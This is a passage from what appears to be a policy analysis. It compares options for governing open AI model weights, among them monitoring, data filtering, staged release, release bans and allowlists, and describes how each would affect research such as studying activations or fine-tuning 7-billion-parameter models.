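| Government monitoring of open models | No effect until the government intervenes | No effect until the government intervenes | No effect |
| Filtering training data | Possible, but some dangerous knowledge is missing | No effect | No effect |
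| Staged release of weights | Delayed for people without early access | No effect | No effect |
| Permanent ban on releasing the strongest models' weights | Only with the developer's permission | No effect | No effect |
| Allowlist with a weight check | Possible if the weights are public and on the list | Temporary changes only | Blocked without an exemption or licence |
| Allowlist with a weight-and-code check | Only with approved programs | Blocked without an exemption or licence | Blocked without an exemption or licence |

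A release ban and an allowlist would affect different researchers. A group that wants to examine the activations of the strongest open models would lose more from a release ban, since an allowlist would still let it study any listed models. A group that fine-tunes 7-billion-parameter models could largely ignore a release ban but would need an exemption or a licence under an allowlist.
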